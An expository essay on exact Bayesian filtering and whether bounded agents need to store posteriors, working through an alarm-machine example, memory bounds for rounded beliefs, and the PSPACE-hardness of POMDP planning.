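# The computational cost of exact Bayesian filtering, and whether it keeps bounded agents from representing posteriors

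## Belief states and the four costs of using them

Bayesian filtering is the task of estimating a hidden state that changes over time, and repeatedly updating the estimate as noisy evidence arrives. Radar systems do this to track aircraft, and physicians do something similar when they follow the course of a disease. The estimate is a probability distribution over the possible states. Filtering is exact when this distribution is the posterior, the distribution that follows by the laws of probability from a correct model and all the evidence so far. An agent (anything that receives observations and chooses actions) can do no better than to act on the exact posterior. In many models, though, computing it takes more time or memory than any real agent has, and it is unclear what such an agent should store instead.

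### Hidden states and the filter

The simplest setting is the hidden Markov model (HMM), a process whose unseen state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. It makes the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one, so once the current state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of a model, not of the system it describes. If the next state depends on the last few states, a modeller can restore the assumption by defining a larger state that includes them.

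A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a hidden Markov model in which an agent also chooses actions and receives rewards or costs. The standard illustration is a robot in an office building with a good map but unreliable wheels and sensors. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, imagine that the robot is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would lose most of this information, and averaging the floors would make no sense.

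The full sequence of observations up to now, with the actions if there are any, is the history. The exact posterior over the current hidden state, given the history, is the belief. A filter is the rule that turns the old belief and a new observation into the new belief, and it works in two steps. Write b(s) for the old probability of state s, a for the action just taken and o for the observation that follows. First comes the prediction, which pushes the old belief through the model's dynamics:

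q(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Then the filter conditions on the observation, by weighting each state according to how well it accounts for o:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · q(s′) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability that the agent should have given to o before seeing it. A hidden Markov model has no actions, so a drops out.

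A machine with two regimes illustrates the arithmetic. At each step, it raises an alarm with probability 0.1 in the low-alarm regime and 0.9 in the high-alarm regime. Between steps, it stays in the same regime with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. An observer hears the alarms but never sees the regime.

Suppose the observer starts with even odds and hears an alarm. Out of a hundred machines, fifty would be in the high-alarm regime. An alarm would sound on 45 of those and on five of the other fifty, so the posterior for the high-alarm regime is 45/50, or 0.9. The forecast for the next step is lower because the regime may switch, and it equals 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If a second alarm follows, the weights are 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.666 and 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.026. The posterior rises to 0.666/0.692, about 0.962, and the forecast for the step after that rises to about 0.777. The forecast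 can never exceed 0.8, however many alarms sound, because even a machine known to be in the high-alarm regime leaves it one time in five.

| Observations so far | High-alarm regime now | High-alarm regime at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| alarm | 0.900 | 0.740 |
| alarm, alarm | 0.962 | 0.777 |
| alarm, silence | 0.240 | 0.344 |
| silence, alarm | 0.760 | 0.656 |

The last two rows contain the same number of alarms but lead to very different beliefs, because recent evidence counts for more than old evidence when the regime can change. A count of alarms therefore can't replace the belief.

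Actions enter the same formula through the prediction step. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands somewhere in a row of four cells, of which the third is the goal, and it can recognise only the goal. It starts out equally likely to be in any of the other three. Each attempt to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. After one attempt, the robot does not see the goal, and its belief over the four cells becomes 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the robot is probably in the fourth cell, even though it received the same uninformative observation both times.

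### Why the belief is enough, and why it may not be necessary

The belief is useful to an agent that must act because it is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to the question asked. The expected cost of an action now is the average of its cost in each state, weighted by the belief in that state, so it depends on the history only through the belief. The chance of each next observation is the number Z, which also comes from the belief, and the filter formula then gives the next belief without using the earlier data again. Repeating this reasoning one step at a time covers every later cost. Working backwards from the final step, Krishnamurthy (2015) proves in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* that some optimal policy chooses each action as a function of the current belief alone.

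The whole distribution matters here, not only the most probable state. The high-alarm regime is more probable after both "alarm, alarm" and "silence, alarm", but an operator who can pay for an inspection might sensibly skip it when that regime's probability is 0.962 and order it when the probability is 0.760. The theorem also requires a correct model, and Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a belief over the current state is no longer sufficient in models where observations or actions take effect with a lag.

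The sufficiency theorem does not imply that an optimal agent must carry a belief, because the raw history is also a sufficient statistic. Hauskrecht calls the history the "complete information state" and treats it as the trivial case. He notes that a belief is often easier to store and handle, since it need not grow with time. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that holds neither. It follows a policy tree, a plan that names a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. An agent with the right tree acts optimally by following the branch for each observation it receives, without ever computing a probability. With two possible observations, a tree for thirty steps has about a billion nodes, but sufficiency theorems do not address size.

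Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical results show that an agent can behave optimally by using beliefs, but leave open whether it must. He then proves a partial converse. Say two histories end in the same observation, and the agent bets on whether a future event will happen, which has probability 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet the same way each time, so it wins half the time on average when it could have won three quarters of the time. Its performance on such pairs therefore falls short by a third, and an agent that does well across many bets of this kind cannot have the same memory state for many such pairs. The theorem requires memory to keep certain histories apart, but not to contain anything that looks like a probability. Nayebi is explicit that no theorem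 of this sort can force an agent to make distinctions that no task tests.

### Four costs

"Exact inference is expensive" can refer to any of four tasks. An agent that uses beliefs has to store its belief, update it, and choose an action from it, and somebody first has to find a procedure for doing all three. Depending on the model, any one of these tasks can take a lot of computation or memory while the others take little.

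The first cost is storage. If the hidden state can take n values, the belief is a list of n probabilities that add up to one, so storing n − 1 of them is enough. For the alarm machine that is a single number, however long the machine has been running, while the history gets one symbol longer at every step. Written as exact fractions, however, the posteriors after one, two and three alarms are 9/10, 333/346 and 2421/2498, and the fractions generally keep getting longer. An agent with a fixed amount of memory must therefore round at some point, even with two states.

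Updating takes little computation when the model is given as a table. For a model with n states, the prediction step multiplies the old belief by an n-by-n table of transition probabilities, which takes about n² multiplications. Conditioning and rescaling add only a few times n more. The table has n² entries, so an exact update takes about as long as reading the model once. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot, with five locations, five degrees of tidiness in the laboratory, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. That makes 400 states and 160,000 multiplications per update, which an ordinary processor does in well under a millisecond. People who say that filtering is intractable usually have in mind factored models rather than tables like this one. Factored models describe a state by the values of many variables, and each further yes-or-no variable doubles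 the number of states.

Choosing an action may take one comparison or a great deal of work, depending on what the agent has been given. Krishnamurthy describes a two-state example similar to the alarm machine. A machine deteriorates, and the operator, who can judge its condition only from the quality of its products, decides at each step whether to keep it or pay for a new one. In problems where the best policy has a threshold, the operator only needs to check which side of the threshold the belief is on. More generally, when there are finitely many actions and observations and a fixed number of steps left, a finite list of vectors can represent an optimal policy. Each vector gives the expected cost of one plan from each hidden state. If the list is short, the agent can quickly weight each vector by its belief, find the lowest total, and perform the first action of that plan.

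Computing the list can be very demanding. Krishnamurthy shows that if the list for the next step has m vectors, the list for this step has up to U × m^Y candidates, where U is the number of actions and Y the number of possible observations. With two of each, and one vector at the end, working backwards gives 2 candidates, then 8, 128 and 32,768, and more than two billion at the fifth step. Many candidates are never the best for any belief, and algorithms discard them, so real lists are often far shorter. In the worst case none can be discarded, and finding an optimal plan is intractable in general. The designer may do this computation once, before the agent acts, and the finished device can still be fast. Learning the model from data, when nobody supplies the tables, belongs in the same category as computing the list.

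### What a hardness result asserts

Computer scientists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input, n. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would yield fast methods for all. These problems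 are called NP-complete, and any problem at least as hard as they are is NP-hard.

#P (read "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask *how many* solutions there are. It matters for inference because a probability is often a weighted count of the ways something could have happened. A typical member is the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, which is the determinant without its minus signs; it counts, for instance, the ways of assigning n workers to n jobs when the table records who can do what. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, notes that computing it is both #P-complete and NP-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as one likes. It contains NP, because a machine can try the candidate solutions one after another in the same memory.

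A hardness result shows that a problem is intractable if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. For PSPACE-hard problems, the assumption is that P and PSPACE differ, which is a safer bet. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96% that November, when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The refuted hypothesis was a stronger claim, roughly that a basic NP-complete problem needs time exponential in the number of its variables. "Intractable" therefore still means "beyond polynomial time", but how far beyond is less certain than before.

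Granting the assumption, a hardness result rules out an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time. It concerns only the worst case as problems grow, so typical instances, or the one a particular agent faces, may still be easy. Unless the result is specifically about approximation, it also doesn't rule out a good approximate answer. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem, and suggests treating NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. I think it is fair to infer from the theory of control above that worst-case hardness is an even weaker guide to the difficulty a bounded agent faces, since the agent needs the posterior only for the histories it actually meets, and only accurately enough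 to pick a good action.

### Fixed by memory, or readable from it

A belief is *fixed* by the memory state if it is some function of what the agent stores, however much computation that function takes. It is *readable* from the memory state if the agent can compute it from what it stores with little computation. A complete log of the alarms fixes the belief, and in this model the belief is also readable from the log, because a thousand entries take a thousand tiny updates. If each update were infeasible, the log would still fix the belief, but no agent could read the belief from it. A memory that holds only the latest symbol does not fix the belief, because the right posterior after an alarm might be 0.760 or 0.962, depending on what came before. Engineers build some controllers this way on purpose; *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026)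 describes designs in which a finite internal state summarises only part of the history.

Ordinary information theory has no room for the difference between fixed and readable. Claude Shannon's measure of information cannot rise through processing: no calculation on the log can make it carry more information about the machine than it already did. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that can. They fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to run, and define the usable information in X about Y as

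I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where each H is the smallest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any predictor in V achieves without X and with it. If V contains every function, this reduces to Shannon's measure. *Conditional probing* (2021) draws the consequence that, for such an unlimited observer, two representations are equally useful whenever each can be translated back into the other. With a limited V they can differ a great deal, and computation can create usable information out of data that already "had" it. Decrypting a text is the example in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026).

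Running a filter does the same thing. It converts the evidence in the log into a form an agent can use at once, without adding any. This also limits what we can conclude from Nayebi's theorem. An agent that stored its whole log in a scrambled form would keep all histories distinct, as the theorem requires, but might still have no practical way of telling which regime its machine was in.

Limits on memory and computation may push a bounded agent in opposite directions. Limited memory appears to favour storing the belief, which in the alarm model replaces an ever-longer log with one number. The log appears to be the better choice when computation is limited, because adding a symbol to it takes almost no computation and inference can wait until an action depends on it, or never happen.

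## Tracking an alarm stream with a few bits of memory

The alarm machine is useful for studying memory separately from computation. Its filter takes only a handful of multiplications per symbol, so an observer can do any calculation the model requires, but may not be able to store an endless record of alarms and silences. How much of that record the observer must keep depends on the decisions it will face.

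### Bets that keep histories apart

Nayebi turns decisions into bets. A test is a finite sequence of actions together with an event in the observations that follow, and the agent bets for or against the event. The alarm machine offers no actions, so there a test is just an event, such as "an alarm at the next step". If the event has probability p given the history, the best bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, where m is the distance of p from one half. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w wins 2mw less often than that. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible, here as a fraction of the best:

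regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

When p is close to one half, m is small, and even an agent that always picks the worse side has little regret, so low regret constrains the agent's choices only on bets with a clear favourite.

An agent that merges two histories, by having the same memory state after both, loses when they call for opposite bets. Nayebi's theorem on memory sets a lower limit on this loss when each bet has a margin of at least γ, averaged over many tests and many pairs of histories that end in the same observation:

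average regret ≥ q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

Here q is the probability that a randomly drawn pair shares a memory state and the test drawn with it calls for opposite bets by that margin. With γ = 1/4, an agent whose average regret is 1% has a q of at most 3%.

On the alarm machine, 1 stands for an alarm and 0 for a silence. The probability of an alarm at the next step is about 0.397 after the history 1110 and 0.274 after 0000. Both are below one half, so the best fair bet is the same, and an agent making fair bets can merge the two histories without loss. An alarm has a probability of at least 0.60 after any history that ends in an alarm, and at most 0.40 after any that ends in a silence. The best fair bet therefore depends only on the latest symbol, so one bit of memory is enough for zero regret.

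A different event can separate the same two histories. The chance of at least one alarm in the next *two* steps is 0.571 after 1110 and 0.474 after 0000. The better side of a fair bet on that event therefore depends on the history, and an agent that merges the two histories has an average regret of at least 5% on the pair.

Adding more events does not always help, however. Nayebi constructs a world in which a hidden coin decides at the start whether the agent will see zeros forever or ones forever. Suppose the probability of zeros is 0.6 in one version and 0.9 in another. Any event about the future then has a probability of 0, 1, the probability of zeros, or the probability of ones. The best side of every fair bet is therefore the same in both versions. Even someone who saw an agent choose the best side of every such bet could not tell from those choices whether the right probability was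 0.6 or 0.9.

Changing the odds removes this obstacle. Let the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. It should prefer the event when p is greater than λ. At λ = 1/3 the agent should bet on the alarm after 1110 and take the ticket after 0000, and merging the two histories costs it at least 8% on average. With many values of λ, its choices trace out p itself. Ten evenly spaced thresholds (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) are enough to see this. An optimal agent prefers the alarm at four of them after 1110 and at three after 0000, which gives estimates of 0.4 and 0.3. For K thresholds, Nayebi proves that

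mean squared error of the estimate ≤ 2 · average regret + 1 / (4K²)

In the alarm model, the probability of an alarm at the next step is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the forecast probability of the high-alarm regime, so an estimate of either one gives an estimate of the other.

An agent's choices pin down its probabilities to within a few hundredths only if its regret is very low. With ten thresholds and an average regret of 1%, the guarantee allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.15, which is more than the difference between 0.397 and 0.274. Adding thresholds barely lowers this bound, because the regret term remains. At a regret of 0.1%, the bound falls to about 0.07.

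### A complete log passes every test

An agent that stores every symbol never merges two histories. It runs the filter over its log whenever someone offers it a bet, so it has no regret at any odds. The threshold theorem recovers probabilities from this agent as accurately as from one that keeps a belief in memory, because the theorem concerns the agent's choices, which are the same whether the agent already had the probability in memory or computed it on demand.

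Nayebi gets a compressed memory only by assuming minimality, which means that an agent separates two histories only if some confident bet requires it. Given this assumption, and tests that cover all the relevant distinctions, any two agents whose regret shrinks to zero end up with the same memory states, apart from their labels. Low regret alone doesn't imply minimality, so something else has to penalize memory use.

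An argument that includes such a cost grew out of Conant and Ashby's well-known 1970 claim in cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so it doesn't establish the claim for every good regulator. Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system perfectly. It counts the regulator as a model if its output is a function of the system's state, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would qualify.

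In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first sees some data X and stores a summary M. Later it receives Y, which determines the decision problem, and it must act on M and Y without going back to X. In the alarm setting, X could be the log so far and Y could be betting odds announced tomorrow.

If two logs lead to the same posterior, the best action is the same for every Y, so a memory that separated the logs would store something useless. If the posteriors differ and at least one possible Y calls for different actions under them, a memory that merged the logs would do worse whenever that Y came up. An optimal regulator that stores as little information as possible therefore has the same M after two logs if and only if they lead to the same posterior. The proof requires a set of decision problems that separates every pair of different posteriors. Bets on the next alarm at all possible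 odds meet this requirement, because some odds always lie between two different probabilities, but bets at odds of one third alone do not.

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", up to a choice of encoding. The memory states could therefore be arbitrary serial numbers, one for each posterior, that mean nothing without the rule the regulator uses to act on them. Each state would determine the posterior, but the argument does not show that the posterior can be read from the state alone.

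The argument also accounts only for the information that Wentworth's regulator stores, and not for the computation needed to turn X into M and to choose the best action from M and Y. This is a large omission, because a regulator that merges logs exactly when their posteriors are equal must have some way to tell when they are.

Unless there is a penalty for using memory and a wide range of later tasks, the claim that a regulator has beliefs can mean very little. Virgo and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic setting, an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as its sensors respond. Regulating here means keeping the agent and its environment within a set of acceptable states, and the beliefs are sets of possible states of the environment. However, the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and may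 be trivial, which is how the paper explains simple robots that do their job with no apparent internal model.

For the alarm machine, Wentworth's result has the odd consequence that a memory separating all the different posteriors also separates all the logs, because no two logs lead to exactly the same forecast. One can even recover the log from the forecast. The forecast for the high-alarm regime is always above 0.6 after an alarm and below 0.4 after a silence, so its value identifies the latest symbol. Undoing that update gives the forecast one step earlier, and repeating the process leads back to even odds. For example, a forecast of 0.344 is below one half, so the last symbol was a silence. Undoing the silence gives 0.74, so an alarm came before it, and undoing the alarm gives the starting point of 0.5.

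The exact belief therefore encodes the whole log in a single number, so storing it saves no memory over storing the log. An agent can save memory only by rounding that number.

### Rounded beliefs

A crude version stores the forecast for the high-alarm regime to the nearest tenth. The exact forecast always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so there are seven possible values, which fit in three bits. When a symbol arrives, the agent applies the filter to the stored value and rounds the result. With seven values and two symbols there are only fourteen cases, and a designer can work them all out in advance:

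| Stored forecast | After an alarm | After a silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (start) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A device with this table does no multiplication. After 1110 it stores 0.4, where the exact forecast is 0.371, and after 0000 it stores 0.2, where the exact forecast is 0.218. The stored values give alarm probabilities of 0.42 and 0.26 at the next step, so the device still chooses correctly on both bets at odds of one third. The stored value stays within 0.045 of the exact forecast, however long the stream runs, because old rounding errors shrink as new symbols arrive.

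Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, use this same alarm machine to determine how memory must grow with accuracy. Their observer keeps one of K labels, which takes log₂ K bits of memory, rounded up, and computes each new label from the old one and the latest symbol. They require the observer's answer to be within a factor of e^ε of the true probability for every future event, however distant or improbable, after every possible history. With ε = 0.1, that allows an error of about 10%. Because the error is relative, the answer is informative even for an event with a probability of one in a million, where an absolute error of 0.045 would make it useless.

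One stored belief can meet this standard for all future events. The probability of any future event is an average of its probabilities under the two regimes, weighted by the belief. If each weight is within 10% of its correct value, so is the average, whether the event is an alarm at the next step or a thousand silences in a row.

Feng and Meng round the log-odds of the belief, the logarithm of the ratio between the two regimes' probabilities. In the alarm model, the log-odds stay between −1.39 and 1.39, and each exact update shrinks an existing error to at most 0.6 of its size. If each rounding adds at most 0.04, the accumulated error cannot exceed 0.04 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.1. A grid this fine has 71 points, and one more label holds the starting belief. Only 29 of the 72 labels ever occur, so five bits are enough to store the current one. By comparison, a log of one symbol per second would take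 86,400 bits after a day.

Five bits may not be the minimum, since Feng and Meng's lower bound for this case is six labels, or three bits. They prove that for small errors the memory required is of order log(1/ε), as both a lower and an upper bound. This holds for any two-regime model in which all transition and observation probabilities are positive and the regimes affect the forecasts. Their construction needs about 3.3 more bits to make the error ten times smaller. The memory it needs doesn't depend on the length of the past or how far away the event is. It does depend on the number of hidden states, because the construction stores one rounded number for each state except the last. This takes little memory with two regimes but an impractical amount with a billion.

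### Generating the stream

An agent might also simulate the machine, for instance to test a plan against many possible runs of alarms. The obvious method is to draw the next symbol from the stored forecast, update the forecast as if that symbol had occurred, and repeat. The agent's state then depends only on its starting state and the symbols it has produced. Language models that feed each generated word back into a fixed-size memory work the same way.

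Generating a long sequence accurately takes more memory than answering questions about it. With K labels, the simulator has at most K different probabilities for the next alarm at any given time, while the true probability takes ever more values as the history grows. Each step therefore involves some loss. Feng and Meng measure it by the KL divergence, which says how much is lost by using one probability distribution in place of the true one. The divergence for a whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at its steps, so small losses add up. Feng and Meng show that if the source has been running for a long time, the total over T symbols is at least

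2 · T · D(K)

where D(K) is the average squared error of the best possible rounding of the true next-symbol probabilities to K values. If the total must stay below a fixed ε while T grows, the rounding has to become finer, and the memory has to grow in proportion to log(T/ε).

For the alarm machine at ε = 0.1, Feng and Meng's constructions need the following amounts of memory:

| Task | Symbols generated | Labels | Bits |
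|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any question about the future | – | 29 | 5 |
| Generate, with total divergence at most 0.1 | 100 | 51 | 6 |
| Generate, with total divergence at most 0.1 | 10,000 | 183 | 8 |
| Generate, with every sequence's probability within about 10% | 100 | 257 | 9 |
| Generate, with every sequence's probability within about 10% | 10,000 | 3,139 | 12 |

These numbers are upper limits. The lower bound for 10,000 symbols is only eleven labels, or four bits, under either standard, so the proof establishes how the required memory grows but not how much a given task needs. For this machine, the upper and lower bounds differ by a few bits under both standards.

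The agent can also avoid the extra memory by simulating the original machine instead. It draws a regime once from its stored belief, then switches regimes and sounds alarms with their true probabilities, so the error in the belief enters only at the initial draw. Adding labels for the two simulated regimes brings the total to 31 states, which still fit in five bits, for a simulation of any length. The drawback is that the visible symbols don't reveal the simulated regime. The memory needed also stops depending on T if the agent tolerates a fixed error per symbol, and developers usually score language models per symbol.

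### Why a summary must be updatable

A summary can be enough for the agent's current decision and still be useless one step later. Suppose the agent can either bet that the next symbol will be an alarm or take a lottery ticket that wins with probability one third. Once two symbols have arrived, the right choice depends only on one yes-or-no fact, whether the last two were both silences. If they were, the probability of an alarm is below 0.30, and the agent should take the ticket. Otherwise it is at least 0.336, and the agent should bet on the alarm.

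A device that stored only that fact could not keep it up to date. The right choice is the same after 11 as after 10, so the device would be in the same state after both. But if a silence follows, the right choice is still to bet on the alarm after 110, while after 100 it is the ticket. The device therefore needs three labels: one for a history that ends in an alarm, one for a single silence after an alarm, and one for two or more silences. The second is also the starting label.

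Feng and Meng note that once a device gives two histories the same label, their labels stay the same after any common continuation, because the device computes every later label from the earlier one and the new symbols. The exact belief has this property because it is all the filter needs from the past. Rounded beliefs have it approximately, as long as the errors fade. A summary designed to answer one question may not have it.

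Updating a count of recent alarms can take far more memory than storing the count itself. The number of alarms among the last 512 symbols takes one of 513 values, so ten bits can store it. But to update it, a device must add the symbol that enters the window and subtract the one that leaves, and the count doesn't record which symbol is about to leave. Feng and Meng prove that a device must store the whole window, all 512 bits, to keep the count exactly right on every possible stream.

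Tolerating some error makes the count much cheaper to maintain. Feng and Meng study a source in which each symbol is a noisy copy of the one n steps earlier, so that the contents of the window really do matter for the future. For a typical error of E, they find that the memory required is of order

n / (1 + E²) + log n

as long as E is well below the natural spread of the count. With a window of 512, a typical error of 2.5 is achievable with 47 bits. The device keeps the totals for the last six completed blocks of 99 symbols, together with a running total for the current block, and estimates how much of the oldest block has left the window. A guarantee that the error will *never* exceed 2.5 takes at least 102 bits. By contrast, if a stream repeats the same 512 symbols forever, the count never changes, and a device can count once and then stop. What makes the count expensive is the information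 about individual symbols that the device needs for later updates.

### Free computation

These bit counts all measure what the observer keeps from one symbol to the next. Feng and Meng state that they do not count the temporary computation used to produce an answer. They also treat the description of the source and the update rule as part of the machine, so these do not count as memory. Nayebi's theorems, like Wentworth's, set no limit on the time an agent may spend between an observation and a decision.

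For the alarm machine these omissions are harmless, since the update fits in a table with fourteen entries. But the definitions would be the same for a source whose filter took a century to run, so an observer could have a five-bit memory and still be impossible to build. The case for rounded beliefs as the natural memory of a bounded agent therefore depends on updates being easy to compute as well as on memory being scarce. It also depends on the agent facing many different decisions, because an agent that only made fair bets on the next alarm would do best to remember only the last symbol.

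## A control problem where the belief is easy and the decision is hard

A rounded belief about the alarm machine fits in five bits, and an agent can act on it with a single comparison. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) constructed POMDPs in which the belief is just as easy to keep, but no known method finds the best action in polynomial time. They proved that optimal planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and can be solved with polynomial memory. Whether bounded agents will therefore not hold exact posteriors, because they could not make full use of them, depends on which part of the problem is hard.

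### A formula as a game against chance

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas. Each variable in such a formula is true or false. The formula consists of clauses, each of which joins a few variables or their negations by "or", and every clause has to hold. In front of the clauses, each variable in turn has a quantifier, either "there is" or "for all". Two small examples are:

- there is x₁ such that for all x₂: (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂)
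- there is x₁ such that for all x₂: (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

The upper formula is true, because both clauses hold whenever x₁ is true. The lower one is false, because it requires x₁ and x₂ to differ, and whichever value is chosen for x₁, x₂ can take the same value. Deciding whether a formula of this kind is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) summarise how the proof turns a formula into a control problem. The process first picks one of the m clauses at random, and the agent doesn't learn which. The variables are then set in order, with the agent choosing the value of each "there is" variable and a coin flip determining each "for all" variable. At the end, the agent receives a penalty of 1 if the secret clause is unsatisfied, and 0 otherwise. With n variables the process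 lasts 2n + 2 steps (the paper printed 2m + 2, which a one-line *Erratum* corrected). The number of states grows roughly in proportion to m × n, so ordinary tables can hold the whole model.

The expected costs for the two examples are:

| The agent sets x₁ to | Cost, true formula | Cost, false formula |
|---|---|---|
| true | 0 | 1/4 |
| false | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the agent sets x₁ to true in the false formula, the clause (x₁ or x₂) holds, and the other clause fails if the coin makes x₂ true. The agent is penalized only if that clause fails and is the secret one, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Setting x₁ to false gives the same probability by symmetry, so the agent can't do better than 1/4.

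The same reasoning works for any formula. If the formula is true, the agent has a strategy with cost 0, because it satisfies every clause however the coins fall. If the formula is false, every strategy leaves some clause unsatisfied for at least one sequence of coin flips, so every strategy has a cost above 0. Computing the lowest achievable cost therefore decides whether the formula is true.

The reduction requires the agent to see the coin flips, because a "there is" variable may depend on all the values before it. The secret clause must stay hidden, because in the false formula an agent that knew the clause could set x₁ to satisfy it and always avoid the penalty.

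Also seeing whether the secret clause is already satisfied doesn't help the agent. A satisfied clause stays satisfied, so nothing the agent does afterwards affects the cost. Until then, the agent follows its plan for the case "not satisfied yet". An agent without this signal could follow the same plan to the end and incur the same cost.

### The belief in the same game

The hidden state consists of the secret clause and whether the values so far satisfy it. The coin flips don't depend on which clause is secret, so the values are no evidence about it. If the agent sees only the values, each clause keeps its probability of 1/m until the end. The values also determine which clauses are satisfied, so the exact belief amounts to m marks, each recording whether one clause is satisfied or open.

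To update the belief, the agent goes through the clauses once and marks those that the new value satisfies. With 100 clauses of three variables each, this takes at most 300 comparisons, and the marks fit in 100 bits. Unlike with the alarm machine, the agent doesn't have to round.

If the agent also sees whether the secret clause is satisfied, its belief is uniform over the clauses consistent with what it has seen. Suppose x₁ is true in the false formula and the agent sees that the secret clause is still open. The agent then assigns probability 1 to the clause (not x₁ or not x₂). An update still takes one pass.

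The agent can immediately calculate the expected cost if the process ended now from the marks, as the number of open clauses divided by m. But to choose the next value, it has to know how well it could do after each option, given every way the later coins might fall and its best reply to each. Twenty choices and twenty coin flips make 2⁴⁰ complete sequences, about a trillion. The agent can search them one at a time in the same small memory, which is why the problem is in PSPACE, but the search takes exponential time.

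The problem is hard because a plan must include responses to chance events. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that without observations the problem is only NP-complete, since a plan is then a fixed list of actions, which is quick to check. Bovy and colleagues note that it is also in NP if every transition and observation is deterministic.

More information about the state doesn't make exact planning easy. Bovy and colleagues let the agent see the true state with probability 1/2 at each step, and prove that finding the best policy is still PSPACE-hard. The agent is now often certain of the state, but it may never see it, and it can guarantee zero cost only if its plan covers that case too. In a process of 82 steps, the probability of never seeing the state is below one in 10²⁴. The hardness of the *exact* problem can therefore depend on differences in expected cost that are too small to matter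 to any real agent.

### Preparation in advance

The designer of the alarm device did all the calculation in advance. Corollary 1 in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's paper implies that this approach fails in general, unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the two differ, no polynomial-size advice lets a polynomial-time controller act optimally in every such problem, however long the designer spends preparing the advice.

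The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them. NP is the first level, with a single "there is". Questions at the second level have the form "is there an x such that every y passes this quick check?" A quantified formula can alternate as many times as it has variables. If two levels were enough for all of PSPACE, the later alternations would not make problems any harder, which complexity theorists generally consider very unlikely.

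To see why the corollary holds, suppose that every formula game had a small, fast, optimal controller. A formula would then be true exactly when *there is* a controller of that size such that, *for all* sequences of coin flips, its choices satisfy every clause. Checking one controller against one sequence is quick because it only requires running the controller. Every quantified formula would therefore reduce to a question at the second level.

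This argument uses only the controller's size, its running time and its choices. The controller could contain a belief, a complete log, the weights of a neural network, or something nobody has thought of. The corollary therefore applies to every optimal agent, whatever it represents, and the limit is the same whether the agent keeps a belief or deletes it.

The limit no longer applies if the advice can be exponentially large, because the advice could then contain a complete policy tree. For a hundred coin flips, the tree has more than 10³⁰ branches.

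### Approximate plans and endless horizons

A bounded agent might accept a nearly optimal policy, and the formula game does not show that finding one is hard. If a formula with m clauses and k coin flips is false, the argument above guarantees only that the cost is at least 1/(m · 2ᵏ). With 100 clauses and 40 coin flips, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁴. A difference that small is enough to prove that exact planning is hard, but an agent that ignored it would lose almost nothing.

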